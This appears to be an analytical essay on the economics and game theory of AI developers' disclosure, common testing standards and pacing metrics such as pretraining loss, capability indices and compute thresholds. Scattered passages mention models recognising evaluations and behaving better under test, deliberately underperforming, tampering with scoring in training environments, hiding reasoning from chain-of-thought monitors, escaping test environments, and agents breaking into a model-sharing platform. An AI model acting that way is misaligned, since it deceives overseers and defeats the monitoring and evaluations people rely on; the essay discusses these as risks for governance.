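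The example optimistically assumes that the developer wants a serious risk taken seriously. Sobel (2007), in *Cheap Talk*, notes that the method fails if the informed party wants the same action whatever the truth is, since it would then always send the same message. This would apply to a developer that wanted permission to release every model. But real statements usually have consequences. A company that misleads a regulator may face lawsuits or lose its reputation, which makes its word more credible than the example suggests.

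Comparisons can be credible even when overall claims aren't. In an example that Wolitzky takes from Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh, a seller has two goods and wants to sell one of them, no matter which. The buyer can't believe a claim that both are excellent but can believe the seller about which is better, and this advice raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a developer might credibly tell outside testers whether its model is more dangerous in biology or in hacking, but only if a bad verdict in either field would harm the developer about equally.

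Having two informed parties can also help. Suppose two developers have tested the same model, and the regulator believes them if they agree and imposes a long delay on both if they don't. Neither can then gain by misreporting alone. But if both want lighter rules, they could gain by agreeing on a false figure beforehand. The delay would also penalize honest developers, whose scores for the same model can differ because they used different tools or computing budgets.

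### Evidence that others can check

A developer with verifiable evidence has less room to mislead. Milgrom (1981), *Good News and Bad News*, considers a seller who can conceal facts about a product but can't misstate them. He shows that a sensible buyer assumes anything withheld is unfavourable, so the seller gains nothing by withholding it. Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument, which appears in Grossman (1981), *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*.

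Economists call the process unravelling. Smith illustrates it with students' grades in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, and it works the same way with test results. Suppose developers' risk scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and only those with scores below 10 publish. The silent developers then average 55, so any developer with a score between 10 and 55 looks better if it publishes. Once they publish, the silent developers average 77.5, and more of them gain by publishing. In the end, only a developer with the worst possible score has no reason to publish, and everyone can infer its score from its silence.

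Milgrom's argument requires the buyer to know that the seller has the evidence. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) offers two theories of why managers still withhold information that wouldn't help competitors. In the version Smith sets out, a manager may have no information and be unable to prove that they have none. A manager with bad news can then stay silent and appear to have nothing to report.

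Smith's equations can be used to calculate which risks developers will conceal. Suppose a risk is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and there is an even chance that a developer has no result. Developers then publish risks below about 0.59 and conceal the rest, and readers who see no result put the risk at 0.59. This greatly benefits a developer that has found a risk of 0.95, but makes one that has no evidence look somewhat worse than the average of 0.5. If the chance of having no result is only 10%, the cutoff rises to 0.76 and fewer developers can conceal their results.

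Requiring developers to declare which tests they have completed would therefore be useful even if they could keep the results private, because readers could treat a withheld result as bad news. But a developer that expected a bad result could skip the test. The model leaves this out because, in it, chance determines whether the manager has information. To prevent developers from skipping tests, the rule would also need a list of tests that everyone had to run.

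A developer can also publish selectively. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the facts the seller has, and shows that the seller then reports the most favourable ones. The buyer correctly assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst fact reported, but still learns less than the seller knows. Similarly, a developer with fifty benchmark results and room for five in its announcement can pick the most favourable five, unless it has agreed with its rivals in advance which five to report.

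Publishing may also help competitors. Smith distinguishes good news that discourages rivals, which a firm is happy to announce, from good news that encourages them to produce more, which it has a reason to withhold. An AI developer's very high score might lead a smaller competitor to give up, or it might show a large one that an approach is worth copying. In the second case, the developer may withhold even a result that would reassure the regulator. Readers who can't tell this reason for silence from the others will draw the wrong conclusion.

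It may not even be clear which results are good news for a developer. A high score on a hacking test can attract customers who want a capable model, but it can also trigger expensive safeguards. The unravelling argument depends on everyone knowing whether the developer wants a high or a low score, and here a missing score might mean the model was either embarrassingly weak or alarmingly strong.

### Choosing a common test

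Even developers who trusted each other's results completely would have to choose which test to run. Suppose developers A and B each prefer a test that suits their own model. The table lists A's payoff first.

| | B uses A's test | B uses B's test |
|---|---|---|
| A uses A's test | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A uses B's test | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Each developer prefers its own test but would rather use the other's than have no common test. Without communication, they may easily choose different tests. In the only equilibrium in which both follow the same strategy, each chooses its own test with probability 3/5, so their choices match 48% of the time and each has an expected payoff of 1.2.

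If the two developers agree to toss a coin to choose the test, they always end up with a common one, and each can expect an average payoff of 2.5. The loser has no reason to back out, since using the winner's test is worth 2 and refusing is worth nothing. They could get the same average without a coin toss by using A's test for biology and B's for hacking, provided the two fields mattered equally.

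The coin toss works because disagreement is worth nothing to either side, but this may not be true for AI developers. A company might like it if nobody could compare its models with its rivals'. Suppose disagreement were worth 2.4 to each side. Both would still accept the coin toss beforehand, because 2.5 is more than 2.4, but the loser would walk away afterward, because 2 is less than 2.4. To prevent this, they would need a binding contract, or a customer or regulator who penalized them for having no common test.

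Companies more often settle such questions by negotiating or by following whoever moves first. *Coordination Through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares these methods in a simple model. A committee, where the parties talk before making any irrevocable choice, is more likely to reach a common standard than a market, where one party commits itself and hopes the other will follow. The committee is slower, but it does better even after allowing for the value of speed, and better still if its members remain free to commit themselves during the talks. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published its own measure of AI's part in research. They were acting more like the market, and readers couldn't compare the resulting figures.

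Standards committees are slow because each side hopes the other will give in. In a working paper on standard-setting organisations, Farrell and Simcoe describe firms with strong vested interests and perhaps no effective way to compromise. The firms argue or hold out until one concedes, which game theorists call a war of attrition.

The table's payoffs show how wasteful this can be. Suppose an agreement loses about 10% of its value for every month the developers argue. In the standard solution, each developer concedes at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between waiting and giving in. They take two and a half months on average to agree. Each can expect a payoff of 2, the same as if it had conceded on the first day, so the delay cancels out what they could gain by holding out.

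Delay has some value if the developers know things about their tests that outsiders don't. A developer that is confident in its test may hold out longer, so the better test may win more often than if one were chosen at random. Farrell (1996), in *Choosing the Rules for Formal Standardization*, studies this trade-off between speed and quality and finds that the war of attrition can be excessively slow. Delay would probably be especially harmful for AI developers, because a test that took two years to agree on might be too easy for the models it was meant to measure.

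### Agreeing before the scores are known

Developers could choose the test before they know how their models will score. In the example, if neither developer knew which test favoured it, each would expect 2.5 from either test and have no reason to prefer one.

Developers usually have some idea which test will favour them, though. Suppose there is a probability q that A's test will still favour A when the next models arrive, and that otherwise B's test will. Then A can expect 2 + q from its own test and 3 − q from B's. If q is 90%, A still gains 0.8 by getting its way, compared with 1 when it is certain. If q is 60%, it gains only 0.2, and the average war of attrition shrinks from two and a half months to about two weeks. So the suggestion works well only if the agreement takes effect after today's advantages have faded. A company whose strength in programming comes from its data and customers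 may expect to keep that strength for several generations of models.

The suggestion also depends on both developers knowing equally little about how they would score on each test. If A could have secretly run both tests, B would have to treat A's preference for one as evidence that A did well on it. B might then oppose a good test because A had proposed it. The developers could avoid this by first agreeing on the type of test and then having an outside body write new questions.

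A result in Lehrer and Samet's *Agreeing to Agree* (2003) gives the suggestion some support. They ask when two people with a common prior can have common knowledge that their probabilities for an event match. Roughly, this requires circumstances in which it is common knowledge that neither can tell whether the event is true, and in which neither could tell even after learning that those circumstances held. If ties are impossible, laboratories that each know their own score can't meet this condition for the event "my score is higher than yours", because whatever list the possible scores are limited to, a laboratory with the highest score on it would know that it was ahead. The same point appears on the paper's title page, about firms that can't agree on the odds that one is more profitable than the other. The laboratories could easily agree on the odds before any of them had a score.

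An early agreement also has to hold once the results come in. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons three months after it had been unable to rule out that a model could help state programmes. A rival might have suspected, rightly or wrongly, that the result prompted the change. Developers who share a threshold would need rules for changing it that don't leave the decision to a developer whose model has just crossed it.

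### When knowing who is ahead adds to the danger

Better information can also make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team gets a random level of capability between 0 and some maximum, then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is subtracted from its capability. The team with the highest result wins, and the winner's safety level is the probability that it avoids a disaster.

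A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster, and when e is 0, it doesn't mind which team wins safely.

When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader has to cut safety just enough to discourage the second team from overtaking it. Suppose the leader is ahead by d and chooses a safety level of s, and the enmity between the teams is e. The second team can let the leader win and expect a payoff of (1 − e)s, or overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − d. The second team prefers to let the leader win if s is no more than d/e. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader therefore chooses a safety level of only 0.2.

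For two teams, the model gives the following chances of disaster.

| Enmity | Range of capability | Neither team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0 to 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row, but it isn't available to developers who test their own models. They have to choose between the last two columns, and which is safer depends on the setting. With moderate enmity and a small range of capability, learning the rival's position lowers the risk from 56% to 42%. A team that learns it is well ahead can be careful and still expect to win, and the team behind is fairly willing to let it. With high enmity and a wide range, the same knowledge raises the risk from 8% to 23%. A team with a capability of 3 out of 4 would take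 full precautions if it knew only its own position, but would cut its safety level to 0.2 if it learned that its rival was at 2.8.

A precise common measure of capability could therefore be harmful if it showed hostile rivals that they were nearly equal. The model may overstate this danger because its teams can't make agreements. Each team chooses its safety level alone, so it can use information about its rival only to decide how much risk to take. Real developers could also use that information to keep conditional promises, such as Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' precautions.

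## Can one measure of general capability serve every developer?

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic argued in public over whether developers could use a single number to decide when to slow down. Both companies favour pacing, or limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. A pacing agreement needs a measure of how far each developer has got, and the two companies' figures on AI's part in research can't be used for this because each company counts different things. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed measuring how well a model predicts text. On 4 December Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, published the same kind of data for Claude, but argued that a limit based on it alone would miss much of what makes models more capable.

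### How pretraining loss works

Developers train a language model in two main stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in enormous amounts of text. Developers then turn this base model into something people can use, largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems, writing working code and answering helpfully. Pretraining loss depends only on the first stage.

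To measure it, a developer takes text that it kept out of training and records the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the mean of minus log p over all N tokens:

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A token to which the model gave a probability of 1/2 adds 0.69 nats to the total, one at 1/4 adds 1.39, and one at 1 adds nothing. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, so the model's average uncertainty is equivalent to a choice between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki reports "log-perplexity", which is the same as the loss.

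Pachocki's test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The first two figures below come from his OpenAI post, *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The other two are from the same post, as reported in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The third column converts each loss into the typical probability the model gave to the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

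| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 47% | New results on open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

### Pachocki's case for a limit

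Pachocki argues that pretraining creates a model's abilities, while prompting, further training and reinforcement learning mostly draw them out. If that is right, loss measures progress in the stage that creates abilities. OpenAI didn't know in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, and it may not be testing for the ones that come next. A limit on loss would still apply to those abilities, but a limit based on a list of dangerous skills would not cover any missing from the list.

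Loss also stays useful for longer than most benchmarks. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, is typical. Understanding AI reports that GPT-2 scored 32.4%, little better than the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1 90.2%. Around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can score much above 93% by answering correctly, and companies have stopped reporting their results. A pacing agreement based on MMLU in 2020 would have been useless within about four years.

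The measure doesn't depend on who does the research either. If AI systems took over most of the work of designing new models, those models' loss would still be a meaningful measure, even though figures about staff productivity would not. Pachocki thinks this will matter soon. After OpenAI upgraded to a model at about 0.76, answers to long-standing mathematical questions began arriving one after another, and he suggests that research on AI itself could change as suddenly. Simple ideas in the field have often gone unnoticed for years, so AI researchers could produce many sudden advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027". OpenAI's loss already fell much faster in 2026, though the company attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation.

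Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects current methods of checking a model's alignment to get worse as models become better at noticing that they are being tested. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he named no first limit and no date. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal also doesn't specify what the milestone is, how to measure it or who would verify it.

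The evidence linking loss to new abilities is weaker than the table suggests. Pachocki matched abilities to losses after the fact, using one company's models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the account of the mathematical results but objects that nearly everything about these models was improving at the same time. The lower loss might have caused the jump, or better reinforcement learning introduced at the same time might have. OpenAI could test this by giving base models with different losses the same later training and comparing the results.

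Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses of the measure, quoted in full in Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. Developers use different test text and different mixtures of training data, so their figures are hard to compare. Loss doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It misses advances outside pretraining, above all chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before answering. And nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach.

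The last of these affects where to put the limits. Some of any text is unpredictable, such as a programmer's choice of name for a variable, so even a perfect model would have some loss. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 44% of the avoidable loss if this floor were 0.6, but only 15% if it were 0.3. Pachocki expects small gains near the floor to bring larger leaps in intelligence, so limits at equal intervals could allow increasingly large jumps in intelligence from one limit to the next.

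### Why one company's 0.8 is not another's

Part of the first weakness is technical, and developers can fix it. Each company splits text into tokens with its own software, called a tokenizer. Loss per token depends on how long the tokens are, so it can't be compared directly between models that use different tokenizers.

| | Tokens | Loss per token | Total loss | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
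| Model A | 250 | 2.0 nats | 500 nats | 0.72 |
| Model B | 200 | 2.4 nats | 480 nats | 0.69 |

Model B predicted the whole passage with less total error than Model A, although Model A looks better on loss per token. Model B's loss per token is higher only because each of its tokens covers more text and is therefore harder to guess. A limit of 2.2 nats per token would stop Model A, the weaker model, and let Model B continue.

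Bits per byte corrects for this by dividing the total loss by the length of the text, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer:

bits per byte = total loss in nats / (0.693 × number of bytes)

The 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2 and converts nats to bits. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested that laboratories might need to report this measure instead of perplexity.

A company can have the same problem when comparing its own models. Zvi Mowshowitz raises the possibility that OpenAI's graph doesn't correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicted as well as GPT-4 would show a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. That apparent decline would be more than half the size of the real improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the shape of OpenAI's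 curve might be an artefact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admitted to having only a small amount of held-out data.

Bits per byte can compare models only if they predict the same text. OpenAI's text comes from its internal codebase (The Vanguard USA, *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*, 2026), which other companies can't normally see. Anthropic uses its own data and units. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights. If Anthropic's curve were 0.1 below OpenAI's, this might only mean that Anthropic had chosen more predictable text.

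In the only direct comparison so far, Microsoft ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test text, with OpenAI's permission, and got a log-perplexity of 0.819. Suleyman put this in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies use the same tokenizer, so the figures are on the same scale. Suleyman called Microsoft's access to the data a special case, and the text may favour OpenAI, whose training data could include more code written in the same style. The comparison shows that two developers can share a measure when one lets the other use its test, but not how either model would do on medical papers or Chinese newspapers.

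A shared test text would need to cover more than one company's code, and developers would have to keep it out of their training data, because a model that has memorised a passage predicts it almost perfectly. Larsen, Lifland and Westover, three researchers associated with the forecasting group AI Futures Project, judge in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) that a reasonable third party could make such a dataset fairly easily. That seems right for a single release, but keeping the dataset secret and up to date for years would be harder.

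### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic responded on 4 December. Mowshowitz had thought that securities law might prevent the company, which had recently gone public, from responding until 14 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) thanked Pachocki for sharing data that laboratories rarely release and called loss an excellent research tool, partly because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan shares Pachocki's main concern, that AI systems might start improving their successors without human oversight, but he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

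The first is that loss doesn't reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared the losses OpenAI had published with scores on a capability index, a single score that Anthropic computes for each model from its results on many benchmarks. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, gives the figures.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
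|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 scores 12 points higher. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140. Faisal quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

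Pachocki had already conceded the point about reasoning, so the two men mostly agree on the facts. They differ on what reinforcement learning does. If it only draws out abilities the model gained in pretraining, its gains should eventually run out, and a limit on loss would also limit the final model, though at a higher level of capability than the base model suggests. If it keeps adding new abilities, a limit on loss would do little to constrain the final model. OpenAI's published curve shows how long reinforcement learning can keep improving models without much improvement in pretraining. As thezvi observes, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although they were released almost three years apart. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, so a limit might be more restrictive now than it would have been in 2024. Neither man's data can show how much further reinforcement learning could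 improve a model at today's loss.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily game the measure. A developer could change how it trains a model so that the reported loss is worse but the model is no weaker, and avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. Before November 2026, developers had little reason to make their loss look worse than it was.

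The third is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers potentially riskier. In reinforcement learning, a model practises in simulated tasks, called environments, that reward it for success. If a flaw in an environment lets the model pass a test by tampering with the scoring, for example, training rewards the tampering. Anthropic has thousands of these environments. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays Anthropic's evidence that flawed environments helped cause some recent incidents.

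To support this, Kaplan cites automated tests of misalignment in recent Claude models, where a lower score is better. Scores fall as the base models get larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This would suggest that larger base models aren't more misaligned, and may be less so. But Kaplan acknowledges that the models have also become better at recognising evaluations, which may make them behave better than usual during tests. The four models also come from one company and differ in more than size, so their scores can't establish how size affects misalignment.

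Kaplan also concedes that a stronger base model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. This favours a limit on pretraining, because it makes the model harder to monitor, and Pachocki wants to protect that ability. Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling what appeared in its written reasoning when testers told it to. Kaplan hopes that developers can keep up by making the monitoring models proportionally stronger, at least for catching specific misbehaviour such as escaping from a test environment. The choice between the two training stages may therefore be a choice between models that are harder to monitor and models that have learned worse habits, and nobody has measured which is more dangerous.

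### What a capability index measures

Kaplan would add three measures to loss: the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. To measure capability, he suggests an index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI says combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues, and resembles the way examiners compare students who took different exams.

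The index gives each model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. It then predicts the model's score on the benchmark with a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

When a model's ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes on either side of that point. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, if a developer's next model improves in ability from 140 to 150, its predicted score rises from 50% to 73%. On an easier benchmark with a difficulty of 100 and the same slope, the same improvement raises the predicted score only from 98.2% to 99.3%. Under this formula, one percentage point near the top of an easy benchmark may therefore represent as much progress as twenty points on a hard one.

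Nobody observes the abilities, difficulties or slopes directly, so a computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. As hugobowne explains in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, not every model has to be run on every benchmark, because the scores of models run on two benchmarks show how the difficulties of those benchmarks compare. The index can therefore put GPT-4 and a 2026 model on one scale even if the newer model was never run on the benchmarks used for GPT-4.

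The scale is partly a convention. If someone added 100 to every ability and difficulty, the differences between them would stay the same, and so would all the predictions. So it makes no sense to say that o3, at 149, is 17% more capable than GPT-4o, at 127. A measure that compares models with people, such as how long a task takes a human expert, has a more natural unit.

Anthropic built its own version of the index by adapting Epoch's software and adding its own benchmarks, according to a digest of the company's system card by hugobowne, in *Epoch AI*. This version uses about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models have results on both the public and the internal benchmarks, so little evidence links the two sets, and the resulting scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's.

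The two versions agree closely on one of Kaplan's models and less closely on another. Epoch AI gives o1 a public score of 142.67, almost the same as Anthropic's 142.5. It gives o3 a score of 147.06, with a 90% confidence interval from 145.34 to 148.51, and Anthropic's 149 is just above that interval. Both versions rank o3 above o1, and the two-point difference in o3's score wouldn't matter for most purposes, but a limit of 148 would stop o3 on Anthropic's scale and allow it on Epoch's. Epoch found that the best reasoning models had been gaining 14 points a year, so two points equal about seven weeks of progress.

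An outsider could settle that disagreement if both versions were public, but Anthropic's internal benchmarks are not. As with loss, each company can compute its own number, but the numbers are comparable only if the companies share what they test on. The index does have a practical advantage over loss, because anyone with access to a finished model can run the public benchmarks, while normally only the developer can measure the base model's loss.

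The index also misses whatever its benchmarks miss. Epoch AI warns that reinforcement learning naturally targets tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that progress on other tasks may have been slower. The 12-point gap in Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3 may therefore overstate o3's lead, because OpenAI trained o3 heavily on the kind of problems that benchmarks contain, and GPT-4.5 may have been better at things that few benchmarks measure. Gaps in the benchmarks are unlikely to explain all of the 22 points between o3 and GPT-4o, which have the same loss.

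Developers can game an index too. A company that wanted a low score could give its model a small computing budget or weak tools. The earlier results on elicitation suggest this could lower the score by more than ten percentage points on some tests and hardly at all on others. A model that recognised a test might also underperform deliberately. A company that wanted a high score could train its model on questions that resemble the benchmark's, raising the score without raising ability. A limit based on the index would remove the incentive to inflate scores but strengthen the incentive to lower them.

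### Gaming a loss limit, and progress in storage

Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example of how a company could game a limit on loss. The company trains an excellent model that never uses the letter Z. The model gives any Z in the test text a probability of zero, and minus the logarithm of zero is infinite, so the model's perplexity is infinite too. It would get the worst possible score and be allowed under any limit.

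Anybody would notice an infinite perplexity, but the same trick can also raise the loss by a less obvious amount. Suppose one token in a thousand contains a Z and the model gives each of these a probability of 10⁻⁴³. Each one adds about 99 nats to the total loss, which raises the average by about 0.1. A model with a true loss of 0.76 would have a measured loss of 0.86, and on OpenAI's scale it would appear to have lost most of the progress made since GPT-4.

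Auditors could catch this by reading the training code and data, or by briefly training the model further to see whether its hidden ability came back. Some cases would be harder to judge because the company might have an innocent reason for what it did. For example, it might train the model to predict several tokens at once or fill in missing words, adopt an unusual tokenizer, or add training data that happens to worsen the loss in a way that is hard to reverse. Larsen and colleagues think that auditors would probably notice egregious gaming and that developers could then amend the standard. But they would want a competent third party to judge, which Pachocki's post doesn't provide for.

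They worry more about stored-up progress, or "overhang". A limit on loss stops a developer from training a better base model, but its researchers can still discover better ways to train one. Suppose, for illustration, that these discoveries double training efficiency every six months. After a year under the limit, a developer could get four times as much out of the same computers. If the limit then ended, or one company broke it, capabilities could jump most of the way to where they would have been without it. Somebody could also leak or steal the unused methods, which would help a developer that had never agreed to the limit.

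Nearly every way of slowing down has some version of this problem. Companies that move computers from capability research to safety research can move them back, and finished models accumulate if companies delay releasing them. A limit on loss might create a slightly smaller overhang than a limit on general capability, because developers can still use their improvements to reinforcement learning while it is in force. Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time did good, and a limit that developers lift gradually may never produce a jump.

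Overall, they think a simple version, in which developers agree not to train models with lower perplexity for at least a few months, would be good but not as good as other pacing proposals. They find it plausible that existing base models are already strong enough for reinforcement learning alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could probably then build smarter systems despite the limit. They would favour the agreement much more if it also restricted research into better pretraining methods. That would deal with the overhang, but it would require monitoring what researchers discover, which is far harder than monitoring one number.

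Larsen and colleagues worry less than Pachocki about the lack of a link between loss and real tasks, or about the unknown floor. These problems make it hard to say when to impose a limit, and Larsen and colleagues think the right time is now. A developer that disagreed about the timing would find both problems serious, because it could not tell from the loss alone whether its next model was the one to stop at.

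### Measuring what goes in

Regulators have often measured the computing power, or compute, used to train a model rather than the model's abilities. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. Pretraining is commonly estimated to take six operations per parameter for each token of training text, so a model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 20 trillion tokens uses about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The developer knows this figure before training starts, and it doesn't depend on tokenizers, test text or benchmarks.

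The compute needed to reach a given level of capability depends on how efficiently each developer trains. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had generally assumed much more. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports McCandlish's conclusion that compute tracks the frontier less closely than people expected, because much of the recent progress came from better algorithms. If AI takes over more of the research into algorithms, capabilities could improve even faster without a large increase in compute.

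A legal threshold at 10²⁶ operations would therefore miss some very capable models. Anthropic called that figure a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. McCandlish says that relying on it left the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models, outside the scope of regulation. Since June Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do and would have more models in the newly covered range. Recommending a rule that would burden it more than its competitors gives Anthropic some credibility, but outsiders can't check its claim about efficiency, and Anthropic admits that it can't see the other companies' data.

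Moving the threshold helps only temporarily, because a better algorithm can bring the same model under the new one. Counting only pretraining compute would also have the same weakness as loss. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) argued in January 2025 that laws in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China largely assumed that AI would advance through larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use. A threshold could include the compute for reinforcement learning, but it still couldn't easily cover the compute that customers use when they let a finished model think for longer.

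A limit on loss handles efficiency gains better than a limit on compute. If a developer finds a way to reach the same loss with half the compute, a limit on loss would still apply to the model. For this reason, a METR employee quoted by thezvi, speaking personally, thought perplexity was a clear improvement on compute, though they doubted it was exactly the right measure.

Another approach is to limit how much of a company's compute goes to improving capabilities, rather than how much goes into any one model. This would slow the discovery of better algorithms as well as the training of bigger models, so it addresses the overhang in methods that worried Larsen and colleagues, though the company could later move the computers back to capabilities work. It is hard to decide which work counts as improving capabilities. For example, an invented company might use its computers as follows.

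| Use | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 60% |
| Training more capable models and related research | 25% |
| Adapting models for particular products | 10% |
| Safety research | 5% |

The company could report that it uses 25% of its compute for capabilities. A critic could say 35%, because work on products often makes models better in general, or 40%, because some safety research does too. Someone who left out customer service because it isn't research would calculate 62.5% from the same records (25 out of the remaining 40). Two companies that use their compute in exactly the same way could therefore truthfully report 25% and 62.5%.

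Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a standard definition that they want to meet three tests: cutting the compute it covers should slow AI progress substantially, companies shouldn't be able to escape it by relabelling their work, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how it classifies a given activity. Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would pass all three, but it would restrict safety research and outside access to models. They prefer to exempt some of this work. When in doubt, they count an activity as capabilities, because they would rather restrict some harmless research than miss research that speeds up AI. They ignore activities that need little compute.

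Their exemptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development are the most likely to cause disputes, and they suggest dropping one or both if the definition proves too hard to apply. For example, training a model to stop cheating on programming tasks makes it both safer and a better product, so a company would have a strong incentive to classify the whole project as safety work. Ignoring low-compute work is sensible for a rule about compute, but it leaves new ideas entirely unrestricted until someone tests them at scale.

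A share also doesn't measure the total. If the invented company doubled its computers and kept its share at 25%, it would do twice as much capability research and still keep its promise. An agreement would have to limit the absolute amount, and that figure would reveal the size of each company's research effort.

### Matching the measure to the promise

The four measures become available at different times, which restricts what a developer can promise with each.

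| Measure | When the developer knows it | A promise it could support | What it can't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | During pretraining | To stop a training run at an agreed point | A ceiling on what the finished model can do |
| Capability index | After training and testing | To delay using or releasing a model above an agreed score | A promise not to build such a model |
| Training compute | Before training | To notify a regulator or accept extra rules | A comparison between developers with different algorithms |
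| Share of compute spent on capabilities | Continuously, from internal records | To move resources towards safety | A judgement about any particular model |

Measures of general capability don't show whether a model can help a novice make a weapon. A high score is a reason to run dangerous-capability evaluations, but it can't replace them, because two models with the same score may differ greatly in biology ability.

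Developers could start without a common scale. Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea as one that laboratories could adopt individually, and each could promise not to let its loss on its own text fall by more than an agreed percentage in a year. This avoids most of the problems with tokenizers and private data, but the same percentage may be a much larger step on one company's text than on another's. It also tends to preserve the existing order, which the leader would probably like. A company that was behind would be agreeing to stay behind, so it would have a reason to insist on a common ceiling that binds the leader first.

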